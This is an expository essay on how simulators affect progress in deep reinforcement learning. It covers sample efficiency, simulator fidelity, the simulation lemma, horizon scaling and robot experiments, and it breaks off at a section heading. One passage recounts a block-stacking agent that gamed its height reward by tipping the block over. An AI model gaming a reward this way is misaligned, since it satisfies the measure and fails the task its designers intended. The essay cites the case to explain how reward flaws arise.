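# Simulators and the pace of progress in deep reinforcement learning

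## What a simulator provides to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training changes the network. The method has produced strong players of Go and video games, and controllers that let four-legged robots climb stairs. Most of these systems practised on a computer, either in the game itself or in a simulator, a program that imitates a real machine or process and computes what would happen next. It is unclear how much of their success comes from how easy it was to get that practice, and how much from better algorithms or easier problems. The answer would help predict where the method is likely to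 work next, since many useful tasks have no good simulator.

### Learning by trial and error

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. The policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. Fifty times a second, ANYmal's policy receives the joint positions, the robot's speed and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and outputs a target position for each joint. The reward is a number computed at every step. It rises when the robot follows the commanded speed and heading, and falls when the robot collides with things or moves jerkily. One turn of this loop (observation, action, reward, next observation) is a sample. An episode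 is one complete attempt, which in this case ends when the robot falls or after 20 seconds. A reset then puts the robot back at a starting point.

An agent that chased only the next reward would plan badly, so the algorithms aim at the sum of all the rewards to come, the return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction for newcomers, gives the usual form, in which each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

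$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, gives the effective planning horizon as 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps here, or two seconds for a robot that acts fifty times a second. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, but when Tessler tried this on Hopper, a standard simulated robot, learning became unstable above 0.99. Below 0.99, the agent did not look far enough ahead to solve the task.

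The agent has to produce its own data by acting, because it isn't given correct actions to copy as it would be in supervised learning. The data it gets depends on how well it currently acts. An agent that walks badly, for example, mostly collects examples of falling over. Many algorithms therefore take new samples from the environment each time the policy changes, so access to an environment matters much more than it does in fields like image recognition, where one fixed set of labelled pictures can serve for years.

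Sample efficiency, which measures how much of this access an algorithm needs, is one divided by the number of samples required to reach a stated score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) compared algorithms on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. Rainbow, then the best algorithm of its family, reached the human level on the median game after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. Its predecessor had needed 70 million frames, and the 2015 system that made the benchmark famous had not reached that level after 200 million. These figures have changed a good deal since. Most people learn to play one of these games within minutes. Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google Brain, agreed that one can ignore sample efficiency in games, where experience is easy to generate, but thought that most real-world settings were different.

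### Cost, throughput, fidelity and delay

"A good simulator" can mean at least four things, and arguments about simulation often slide between them.

A simulator can give a learning agent samples that take few resources to produce. A simulated step uses a little electricity and a share of a computer, while a real one can wear out equipment, require supervision and sometimes cause damage. Chi (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising among the places where data is expensive, slow or risky to collect. Some samples need a lot of computation even when they are produced entirely on a computer. In neural architecture search, where the agent designs neural networks and is rewarded for their accuracy, every sample requires training a whole network.

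Throughput is the number of samples produced per unit of clock time, across all parallel copies of the environment. Published figures are not always comparable, because researchers time different things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, multiply the number of copies by the steps each one takes and divide by the time spent on physics alone. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on a widely used robot simulator, divides by simulation time plus learning time, which gives a lower figure that better reflects how long a researcher waits. Throughput also depends on the task. With camera images as the observation, *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports about 403,000 steps a second for balancing a pole on a cart and about 37,000 for a robot arm, on the same software.

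Fidelity is how closely the simulator's responses match those of the system where the policy will be used. Zhang and colleagues measured it separately from speed. They rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds, and repeated this 16 times. They then built the same scene in seven simulators, using the masses and friction they had measured in the laboratory. The score is the average distance the simulated cubes would have to move to match the real scatter. The two best simulators, ManiSkill and MJX, scored about 2.5 and 4.0 centimetres. The test covers one scene with one kind of collision, so it does not establish a general ranking, but it shows that simulators given the same measured inputs can differ in how closely they match reality.

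A single project may also have to trade speed against fidelity. To gain speed, Rudin and colleagues simulated contact only at the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base. They could not simplify the motors, whose behaviour is hard to model, so they used a separate neural network to compute the torques.

The last property is feedback delay, the clock time between an action and the reward that shows whether the action was good. This is different from the number of steps in between, though people easily confuse the two. A game of Go may take a couple of hundred moves to decide, but a computer can play them all very quickly. A drug trial may involve few decisions and still take months.

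### A day of simulated experience

If 4,096 copies of a simulated robot each run at ten times real speed, together they gather 40,960 days of experience, or about 112 years, in one day. A single real robot gathers 24 hours in that time, and only if it never has to be charged, repaired or stood up after a fall. At fifty actions per second of experience, the simulation produces roughly 177 billion samples a day, compared with 4.3 million from the real robot.

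The number of copies comes from a real case, but the tenfold speed does not. Rudin and colleagues trained their final policy with 4,096 simulated robots through 1,500 updates of 98,304 samples each. Those 147 million samples, or about 34 days of walking, took just under 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations side by side. Each robot moved at only about 0.6 times real speed, including learning time, so all of the acceleration came from running many at once. Newer software is faster. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) report in *LocoMuJoCo* up to 730,000 steps a second on one consumer GPU, and the policy they put on a real humanoid acts fifty times a second. If each counted step is one such action, one GPU at peak speed produces about 40 years of experience a day, so producing 112 years in a day would take about three.

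Running more copies of a simulator raises throughput but doesn't shorten the delay before each result. A 20-second episode at 0.6 times real speed takes about 33 seconds whether one robot is running or four thousand. Rudin and colleagues ran into this limit when they added robots while holding the number of samples per update fixed. Each robot then contributed a shorter stretch of walking, and the algorithm struggled to learn when that stretch fell below about 25 consecutive steps (half a second). Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and then the gains slowed. Half a second is short because the consequences of a bad step arrive quickly. If they took a month to appear, a thousand copies running at real speed would produce a thousand results after a month, and only a simulator that runs faster than real time could shorten the wait.

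Even 112 years of practice in a simulator don't help much if the simulated floor has the wrong friction. Whether that experience is useful outside the simulator depends on how accurate the simulator is and what people want it for.

### Two reasons to build a simulator

Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, separates two uses of simulators that researchers tend to confuse. A "digital twin" is accurate enough to train the final policy, which then runs directly on the real system, as ANYmal's did. A "vibe simulator" is a crude stand-in that captures only the essential dynamics. Researchers use it to check that their method of collecting data, learning from it and evaluating the result works as a whole. They then discard the trained policy and run the method on real data.

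The distinction came out of a misunderstanding. Jiang had suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and a collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of a twin, but Jiang wanted a simple sandbox for ruling out methods that had no chance of working.

Sample efficiency matters less with a twin than with a crude simulator. Samples from a twin take only computation, so an algorithm that uses ten times as many can still be the better choice if it processes each one quickly. The 147 million samples behind ANYmal's walk took 20 minutes. With a crude simulator, each simulated sample stands for one that somebody will later have to collect on the real system, and collecting 147 million from a real robot would take 34 days of continuous walking without a breakdown. A crude simulator therefore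 has to impose the real system's restrictions, or testing an algorithm in it is worthless.

Jiang uses this distinction to explain an old dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the hard Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by having the emulator jump back to situations it had reached before. Critics called this cheating. In Jiang's view, it is legitimate if the intended application has an accurate simulator, but not if the algorithm is meant for a real system, which nobody can rewind. Jiang concedes that some of the post may be "armchair theorizing", and it offers no data. The distinction still seems right, and it means that simulation that takes little compute can speed up the field both by training the policies people use and by letting researchers find out sooner whether an idea fails. Jiang's students often need weeks or months of attempts before a standard algorithm works on a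 new problem, even in simulation. Atari and other benchmarks have served the whole field as sandboxes for testing ideas, though Jiang also mentions the risk that algorithms end up fitted to the benchmarks.

### Irpan's list and the confounding problem

Irpan's essay contains an early statement of the idea that deep reinforcement learning succeeds where experience is easy to generate, though he offered other explanations too. From the successes known in early 2018, he identified five properties that make learning easier. He wrote that none is required, but the more of them a problem has, the better.

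1. It is easy to generate nearly unlimited experience, as in Atari, Go and chess.
2. Someone has simplified the problem. OpenAI's first bot for the battle game Dota 2 played only the early game, one against one, with a single character on both sides.
3. The agent can learn by self-play, that is, against copies of itself.
4. There is a clean reward that the agent can learn from and cannot game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
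5. If the designers have to shape the reward by adding points for intermediate progress, those points come quickly and often. In Dota 2 they can come from every monster killed and every hit landed.

Irpan called his criterion for a success very subjective. He also drew the list from cases he already knew, so later successes are a fairer test of it than those cases are. About two years later, Tessler argued in a reply that most of Irpan's complaints no longer held. He gave part of the credit to better algorithms and part to "extreme rates of parallelism", that is, to simulation.

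The properties on the list tend to occur together, which makes the list hard to use as evidence. The simplified Dota 2 match has the last four, and also the first if the game runs fast enough on enough machines, which Irpan left open. An agent's success there therefore doesn't show which property was responsible. The properties overlap because the environment is a program. The score is already in memory, a reset takes an instant, and a second copy of the policy can play the other side. Irpan makes the same point about simulated robots, where the program stores the position of every object, so the reward for reaching a target can be the distance to it. A real robot would need sensors good enough to measure that distance.

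Simulators provide clean rewards and easy resets as well as many samples, so part of what looks like a rival explanation for progress is an effect of having a simulator. Estimates of what simulation contributes will be larger if they include these benefits than if they count only the volume of samples. There is also a selection effect, since researchers under pressure to publish will test their ideas where experiments are easy to run.

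The most informative cases have some of these properties but not others. Neural architecture search had a clean, finely graded reward, but each sample took a lot of computation. By Irpan's account, it reached state-of-the-art designs after 12,800 samples, while other environments took millions. This suggests that the number of samples is not all that matters. Some of Irpan's best examples of failure had plentiful samples but a flawed reward. In one, an agent had to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to tip the red block over instead. More simulation would not have helped, because the agent was already doing well by the measure it was given.

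Individual cases differ in too many ways to settle much. A controlled experiment can keep the task, reward and resets fixed and change only the simulator's accuracy or the amount of simulation, as Rudin and colleagues did with the number of robots. Theoretical analysis can show how the number of samples an algorithm needs should grow with simulator error and task length. Training on real equipment removes the simulator but keeps the same reward, at least where engineers can measure success automatically. Records over time also help separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more practice. Algorithms have improved if they need fewer samples each year to reach a fixed score. When scores rise only as fast as the amount of practice, the added practice is the likelier cause.

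## What theory says about simulator error, delay and cost

A policy's expected return in the simulator usually differs from its expected return in the real system. The standard bound on the gap is the simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The paper considers an agent that explores an unknown environment, counts what follows each action, and plans using a model built from those counts. Kearns and Singh needed to know how accurate the counts had to be for the plans to work in the real environment. The same mathematics applies to a robot simulator with the wrong friction.

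### The simulation lemma

The lemma concerns a Markov decision process, a task in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The simulator has its own reward function $\hat R$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$. A policy's value $V(s)$ is its expected return from state $s$ in reality, and $\hat V(s)$ is its expected return from $s$ in the simulator. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

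The simulator's error has two parts. The reward error $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between $R$ and $\hat R$ for any state and action. The transition error $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest L1 distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ for any state and action, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. For example, if a robot slips on 2.5% of its steps in reality and on 2% in the simulator, the probabilities of slipping and of not slipping are each off by 0.005, so the L1 distance is 0.01.

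For every policy and every starting state, in the form given in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026),

$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

The proof is short. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting the simulator's version of that equation from the real one leaves

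$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)\,V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\,\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

The proof bounds Δ, the largest gap in value over all states. The difference in rewards contributes at most $\varepsilon_R$. The wrong probabilities shift at most $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability from some next states to others. This has the largest effect when the probability moves from a state worth $V_{\max}$ to a state worth 0, so it contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2$. The gap in value one step later contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. So Δ is no larger than $\varepsilon_R + \gamma\varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2 + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

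Kearns and Singh's own version was weaker. They bounded the error in each transition probability separately, and the error they allowed was inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. The number of states does not appear in the L1 version.

For a simulator with perfect rewards, a transition error of 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, setting γ = 0.9 gives a $V_{\max}$ of 10 and a bound of 0.45, or 4.5% of $V_{\max}$. With γ = 0.99, $V_{\max}$ is 100 and the bound is 49.5, or about half of $V_{\max}$. The bound is larger with the same simulator error because the policy has to look ten times as far ahead. Keeping the bound at 5% of $V_{\max}$ requires a transition error of about 0.011 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

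When the horizon grew by a factor of ten, the bound, measured in units of reward, grew by a factor of 110. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a quadratic dependence on the effective horizon, and notes that errors in the reward matter less. Their contribution grows only linearly with $1/(1-\gamma)$, because a wrong reward does not send the agent to the wrong state.

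### Choosing a policy in the wrong simulator

The lemma compares a single policy's value in the simulator with its value in reality. Training also involves choosing between policies, and the errors can add up if the simulator underrates the best policy and overrates another. Suppose policy A is worth 10 in reality and 8 in the simulator, while policy B is worth 6.1 in reality and 8.1 in the simulator. Each simulated value is off by 2, but training in the simulator will produce B, which is worth 3.9 less than A in reality.

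*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) includes the general proof. The policy that is best in the simulator scores at least as high there as the truly best policy does. The real loss from using it is therefore at most the simulator's error on that policy plus its error on the truly best one, and this sum is at most twice the lemma's bound. In the example with γ = 0.99, twice the bound is 99% of $V_{\max}$, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

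Training selects for only one of the two errors, overrating. A stronger optimizer searches more policies, so it is more likely to find one whose high score depends on a mistake in the simulator. Domain randomization, or training across many randomly altered versions of the simulator, is partly a defence against this, since a policy gains little from a mistake that most versions don't share.

### Why the bounds are often loose

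Simulators with errors well above 0.01 have produced useful policies, so the bound must overstate the damage in many practical cases. Part of the excess comes from the proof. The usual derivation moves another $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability to the worst place at every step, without checking whether any is left to move. At a transition error of 0.01, it has misplaced 150% of the probability after 300 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two worlds still share. At least $(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^t$ of it still agrees after $t$ steps, which is 22% after 300. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the exact worst case:

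$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

With perfect rewards and a transition error of 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon 1/(1−γ) | Usual bound, share of V_max | Exact worst case, share of V_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 49.5% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 500% | 83% |

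The usual bound is close to exact for short horizons, but for long ones it exceeds 100% of $V_{\max}$, which is meaningless because no two values can differ by more than that. The exact figure of 83% is still alarming, and no proof can lower it, because Lobel and Parr found an environment where the error is exactly that large. It has one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives none. In reality the agent stays in the rewarding state, but in the simulator it moves to the other with probability $\varepsilon_P/2 $ per step and never returns.

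In most tasks, simulator error does less damage than in this worst case. A walking robot that slips can often recover within a second, so the simulator's error about slipping affects only that second of reward, not the rest of the episode. The worst-case calculation also uses the simulator's largest error, even if it occurs in a situation that the policy never reaches. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) uses a finer version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. By this measure, a simulator can be badly wrong about a robot lying on its back and still be accurate for a policy that doesn't fall.

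Measuring error in L1 distance has a more basic problem for physical simulators. Suppose both the world and the simulator are deterministic, and the simulator puts a robot's foot one millimetre from where it really lands. All the simulator's probability is then on the wrong next state, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, just as it would be if the foot were a metre off. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) has a version of the lemma that measures error as a distance between states. This version assumes that small differences don't grow much from one step to the next. At γ = 0.99, they can grow by a factor of at most about 1.01 per step, including the effect of the policy's own reaction to the difference. Smooth motion may satisfy this, but collisions often won't, since a ball that strikes a stack of cubes slightly off centre can scatter them quite differently.

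### How one mistake can make a simulator useless

These reasons suggest the bounds are too pessimistic on average, but they don't rule out bad cases. Jiang, who later drew the distinction between digital twins and crude simulators, constructed one in which the simulator has a single error. An agent on a grid must pass through the only gate in a wall to reach a reward, and hitting the wall ends the episode. The simulator is correct except that it shows the gate as more wall. No policy can reach the reward in the simulator, so practice there is worthless, and the agent has to try every piece of the wall in reality. The number of real attempts grows with the size of the world, as it would without a simulator.

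This example is consistent with the lemma. The simulator is completely wrong about one action in one place, so $\varepsilon_P$ is at its maximum and the lemma guarantees nothing. The example also shows that being right about 99.9% of situations guarantees little.

Jiang avoids this problem by requiring the simulator to be optimistic. An agent will try a gate that exists only in the simulator, find a wall, and correct the error, but it will never look for a real gate that the simulator omits. Jiang therefore assumes that the best value in the simulator is at least as high as the best real value, and that this remains true whichever of the simulator's errors are corrected. The second condition is needed because a simulator with one gate in the wrong place has no gate at all once the agent corrects that error, which makes it useless. Under this assumption, his algorithm repeatedly runs the simulator's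 best policy in the real world, collects data where the result falls short of the prediction, and corrects those entries. The number of real attempts depends on the number of wrong entries, the length of the episode and the desired accuracy, but not on the size of the world.

The guarantee is still demanding. For episodes of 100 steps and a tolerated loss of 10% of the maximum return, an entry counts as correct only if its probabilities are off by less than about one in a million. The dependence on episode length is a fourth power, which Jiang himself calls unreasonably high. The qualitative lesson is more useful. A simulator that wrongly permits things is easier to repair than one that wrongly forbids them, if the agent can go back and forth between simulator and reality. Jiang also proves that no algorithm can achieve a comparable guarantee without this back-and-forth.

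### What it is worth to query any state

A simulator can often place the agent in any state, let it try an action, and then return it to the same state to try another. This would be an advantage even if simulated samples cost as much as real ones. Theorists call this kind of access a generative model. The learner specifies a state and an action, and receives a random next state. A real robot has to reach a state before it can learn what happens there. Kearns and Singh considered that even a reset button makes the learner's problem easier, and their own agent did not use one.

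A simple lock shows how much this can matter. It has 20 positions and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent that presses buttons at random needs about two million presses, on average, to get 20 right in a row. An agent that remembers what each button did and returns to the first position it hasn't solved needs at most 230 presses. With a generative model, the agent can learn what both buttons do at every position in 40 queries.

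The general method is equally plain. In Jamieson's course slides from the University of Washington, the learner queries the simulator a fixed number of times for every state and action, builds a model from the observed frequencies, and computes the best policy for that model. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found how many queries suffice. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated error of ε in the values, the number is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

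$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) extended the result to the policy itself. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removed the remaining logarithmic slack, in a setting that the paper calls "highly idealized".

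The number of samples grows with the cube of the horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000 if the tolerated error stays the same in units of reward. The same change also makes the values ten times as large. If the tolerated error is instead a fixed share of $V_{\max}$, two of the three powers cancel and the number of samples grows only tenfold, in proportion to the horizon.

An agent that must explore has to reach each state by its own actions. In Kearns and Singh's analysis of this problem, doubling the number of states multiplied the number of visits required at each state by 16, but much of that increase turned out to come from a weakness in the proof. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) bounds the total reward that an exploring agent loses while it learns in episodes of $H$ steps, with a reset after each. Over $T$ steps,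 the bound is about $\sqrt{HSAT}$. The average loss per episode falls to ε after roughly $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is the generative-model formula with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

So in the long run, a careful explorer with resets needs about as many samples as a learner that can query any state. In the 2017 analysis, this rate applies only after about $H^3S^3A$ steps, which is four quadrillion for 1,000 states, four actions and 100-step episodes. Later analyses have reduced this threshold. The algorithm must also explore methodically, by favouring actions whose consequences are still uncertain. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) proved that a simple algorithm that builds no model of the world can also explore efficiently, at a somewhat worse rate in $H$.

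Most deep reinforcement learning agents explore less methodically than this. They add some randomness to their actions, much like the agent that presses buttons at random, so the gap in practice may be nearer to the two million presses than to the 230. This gap helps explain why Go-Explore, which had the emulator jump back to earlier situations, did so well on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The formulas don't apply to such problems because they count states one by one, and an Atari screen or a robot's joint angles have far too many.

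### Shorter plans for worse models

If errors compound over the horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by not looking so far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that makes the trade-off explicit. The task has a true discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which determines how well the agent really did. The agent plans with its own γ, which may be smaller, in a model estimated from $n$ samples of every state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

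$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The left term is the loss from short-sightedness, which vanishes when γ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right term is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows quickly with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value that rises with the amount of data.

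The quantity $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, unless there are ties. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be. Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting in supervised learning, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small data set. An agent that looks far ahead chooses among more policies, so chance features of its data can mislead it in more ways.

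They checked this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. When the model came from only a few samples of each state and action, real performance first improved as γ increased and then got worse. Performance measured in the inaccurate model kept improving, so an agent that judged its policy by the model would not have noticed the decline. With more samples, the best γ moved towards 0.99.

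The bound on the loss from planning with a short horizon is also loose. Planning with γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 could lose up to 90% of $V_{\max}$, but only in a task where nearly all of the reward lies beyond the shorter horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* shows that properties of the rewards and dynamics limit this loss when the model is accurate. The right horizon may also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimated how much error accumulates around each state and planned further ahead where the model was good, which made learning more efficient than with the methods it was compared to.

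The 2015 result covers models estimated from limited data, whose errors are random. A simulator built by engineers has systematic errors, such as a motor that is always slightly too strong, so the result does not apply directly. The simulation lemma does apply, and it supports the same conclusion. Crude simulators should help most where the consequences of an action show up within a few steps, or where designers can shape the reward so that they do.

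### How the number of samples grows with the horizon

Long horizons require more samples even in a perfect simulator, because the agent has to learn which of its many actions led to a reward. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) worked out how this requirement grows for policy-gradient methods, the family used to train ANYmal. These methods use samples to estimate how each of the network's weights should change. The noisier the estimate, the more samples the algorithm has to average.

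The argument uses a deliberately simple setting where each step is independent of the last, so that an action affects only the reward that immediately follows it. The algorithm doesn't know this, and credits each action with the rewards of roughly the next $h$ steps. Hilton and colleagues define $h$ by γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), which makes it about twice the horizon 1/(1−γ) used above. All the later rewards are then pure noise. A reward $k$ steps later enters with weight $\gamma^k$ and adds variance in proportion to $\gamma^{2k}$, so together they add

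$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac14\left(h + \frac1h - 2\right)$$

times the variance of a single reward. The total noise has one part that belongs to the task and doesn't depend on $h$, and another that grows almost exactly in proportion to $h$. If the variance doubles, averaging over twice as many samples restores the original precision. The number of samples needed to reach a given score should therefore be a linear function of $h$ with an intercept, $a + bh$.

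The intercept matters in practice. If $a$ is one million samples and $b$ is 10,000, extending the horizon from 1 step to 100 only doubles the number of samples, from about one million to two million. Extending it from 100 to 1,000 raises the number to 11 million, and beyond that the number of samples is nearly proportional to the horizon.

To test the prediction, Hilton and colleagues turned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement learning task. At each step the agent sees a random digit and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Looking ahead doesn't help, so they could vary $h$ from 1 to 256 without changing the task. They trained networks of many sizes for about 34 million steps each and recorded when each one's failure rate fell to 1%. The number of steps this took closely fit a straight line in $h$ with an intercept, though the fit was worse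 for large networks and short horizons. At very short horizons, increasing the horizon slightly reduced the number of steps, which they attributed to poorly tuned training settings.

This confirms the argument in the setting it was made for. In most tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the agent must also explore to find any reward. The analysis leaves that out, so it covers the difficulty of assigning credit among rewards that the agent does receive. In the lock with 20 positions, the main difficulty is reaching the reward once. Forecasters who use an "effective horizon length" combine such difficulties into one number, and the MNIST result isolates only part of it. The rule also counts steps, not clock time, so it has no term for feedback delay.

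### The combined cost of the network and the environment

Hilton and colleagues also asked how large the network should be. Game scores are awkward for this, because they rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, getting from 0 to 5 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but getting from 15 to 20 takes little more. They therefore rated each policy by the smallest amount of computation that would train a network of any size to the same score, and called this its intrinsic performance, $I$. Across three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and the MNIST task, it roughly followed

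$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{c_1}{N^{p}} + \frac{c_2}{E^{q}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network, $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. A larger network can make up for fewer interactions, and the reverse, but only up to a point. For the hard version of StarPilot, they extrapolated to an infinitely wide network and found that it would still need about half as many interactions as their largest real one to reach the same score.

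The balance between the two depends on what the environment costs. Research on sample efficiency counts only interactions, as if the network were free to run, while studies of training compute often ignore the environment. Hilton and colleagues combine the two in a single formula:

$$\text{total cost} \propto (N + N_e)\,E$$

Here $N_e$ is the compute used by one environment step, expressed as the number of parameters in a network that takes the same compute to run. If $N_e$ = 100,000, each interaction takes 110,000 units of compute with a 10,000-parameter policy and 200,000 with a 100,000-parameter policy. The larger policy uses less compute in total if it reaches the same score with fewer than 55% of the interactions. If the environment took no compute, that threshold would be 10%.

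This leads to their rule that it is usually inefficient to train a network that is much cheaper to run than its environment. Most of the money then goes on simulation, and a larger network would get more out of each sample at little extra cost. They limit the rule to training from scratch. The rule also explains why fast simulators go with small networks and enormous numbers of samples, while slow, detailed simulators need larger networks and fewer samples. This formula also omits clock time, so a project where each result takes a month would need another term.

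The authors don't trust the exact values of their fitted constants because they took several measurements from each training run where separate runs would have been more accurate, the exponents shifted during training, and learning curves in this field are noisy. Some differences are too large for these problems to matter. For example, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with $h$ = 1 to use computation efficiently. The authors suspect that Dota 2's longer horizon, in a broader sense than the discount factor captures, is a large part of the reason.

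Hilton and colleagues also made a rough comparison with people. With StarPilot slowed to three frames a second, a person reaches a score of about 20 after a few episodes. By extrapolation, an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, around 10,000 times as many as the person. In Dota 2, they guess that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match what such a network achieves after 5 billion interactions, which is 100 to 1,000 times fewer interactions. They consider the StarPilot comparison unfair because much of the network's training goes into learning to interpret images, which people can already do. The Dota 2 comparison is fairer because the agent receives the state of the game as structured data, though human players still bring a good deal of relevant intuition. All of these networks were trained from scratch, and Hilton and colleagues expect the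 gap to be smaller for networks that have already learned useful representations elsewhere.

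## Experiments that vary the simulator or the amount of simulation

The simulation lemma implies that a more accurate simulator is safer to train in, but it doesn't account for how long the simulator takes to run. More detailed physics usually slows the simulator, so a team with a fixed number of days gets fewer samples. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) tested this trade-off by training the same robots on the same task with and without simulated physics.

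### Walking robots trained without physics

The robot had to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building. It had a depth camera and the goal's position relative to itself, but no map. Truong and colleagues split the control into two levels. Once a second, a learned policy used the depth image to set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. A walking controller designed by engineers then moved the legs to produce that motion.

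The experiment compared policies trained at two levels of simulator fidelity. In the "dynamic" version, the simulator ran the walking controller and computed joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second. The "kinematic" version did not simulate the legs. It calculated where the robot would be after one second at the chosen speed and moved it there, or left it in place if it would have hit something.

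The experiment covered two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, which share a physics engine, and three four-legged robots (Unitree's A1 and Aliengo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot). Truong and colleagues trained each combination from three random starting points. They trained each policy on eight GPUs for three days and tested it on 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned interiors.

In a test with full physics, the kinematic policies did better than the dynamic ones, even though the dynamic policies had trained with full physics. For the A1 trained in iGibson, the kinematic policy succeeded in 62.1% of episodes and the dynamic one in 24.2%. This comparison is fragile, because the test used a different walking controller from the one the dynamic policies had trained with. In a repeat of the test with the training controller, the kinematic policies still did better in every case except the A1 in iGibson.

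They then ran the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, with 15 attempts for each kind of training. Path efficiency in the table compares the distance walked with the shortest route and counts a failure as zero. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Real success | Path efficiency | Commands per attempt | Near-collisions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
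| Dynamic, Habitat | 40% | 28% | 108 | 41 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | about 67% | 47% | 77 | 13 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 100% | 83% | 26 | 3 |

The paper's opening figure shows a success rate of 20–60% for the dynamic policies, but its results table lists those rates as simulation results.

### Too little practice or the wrong physics

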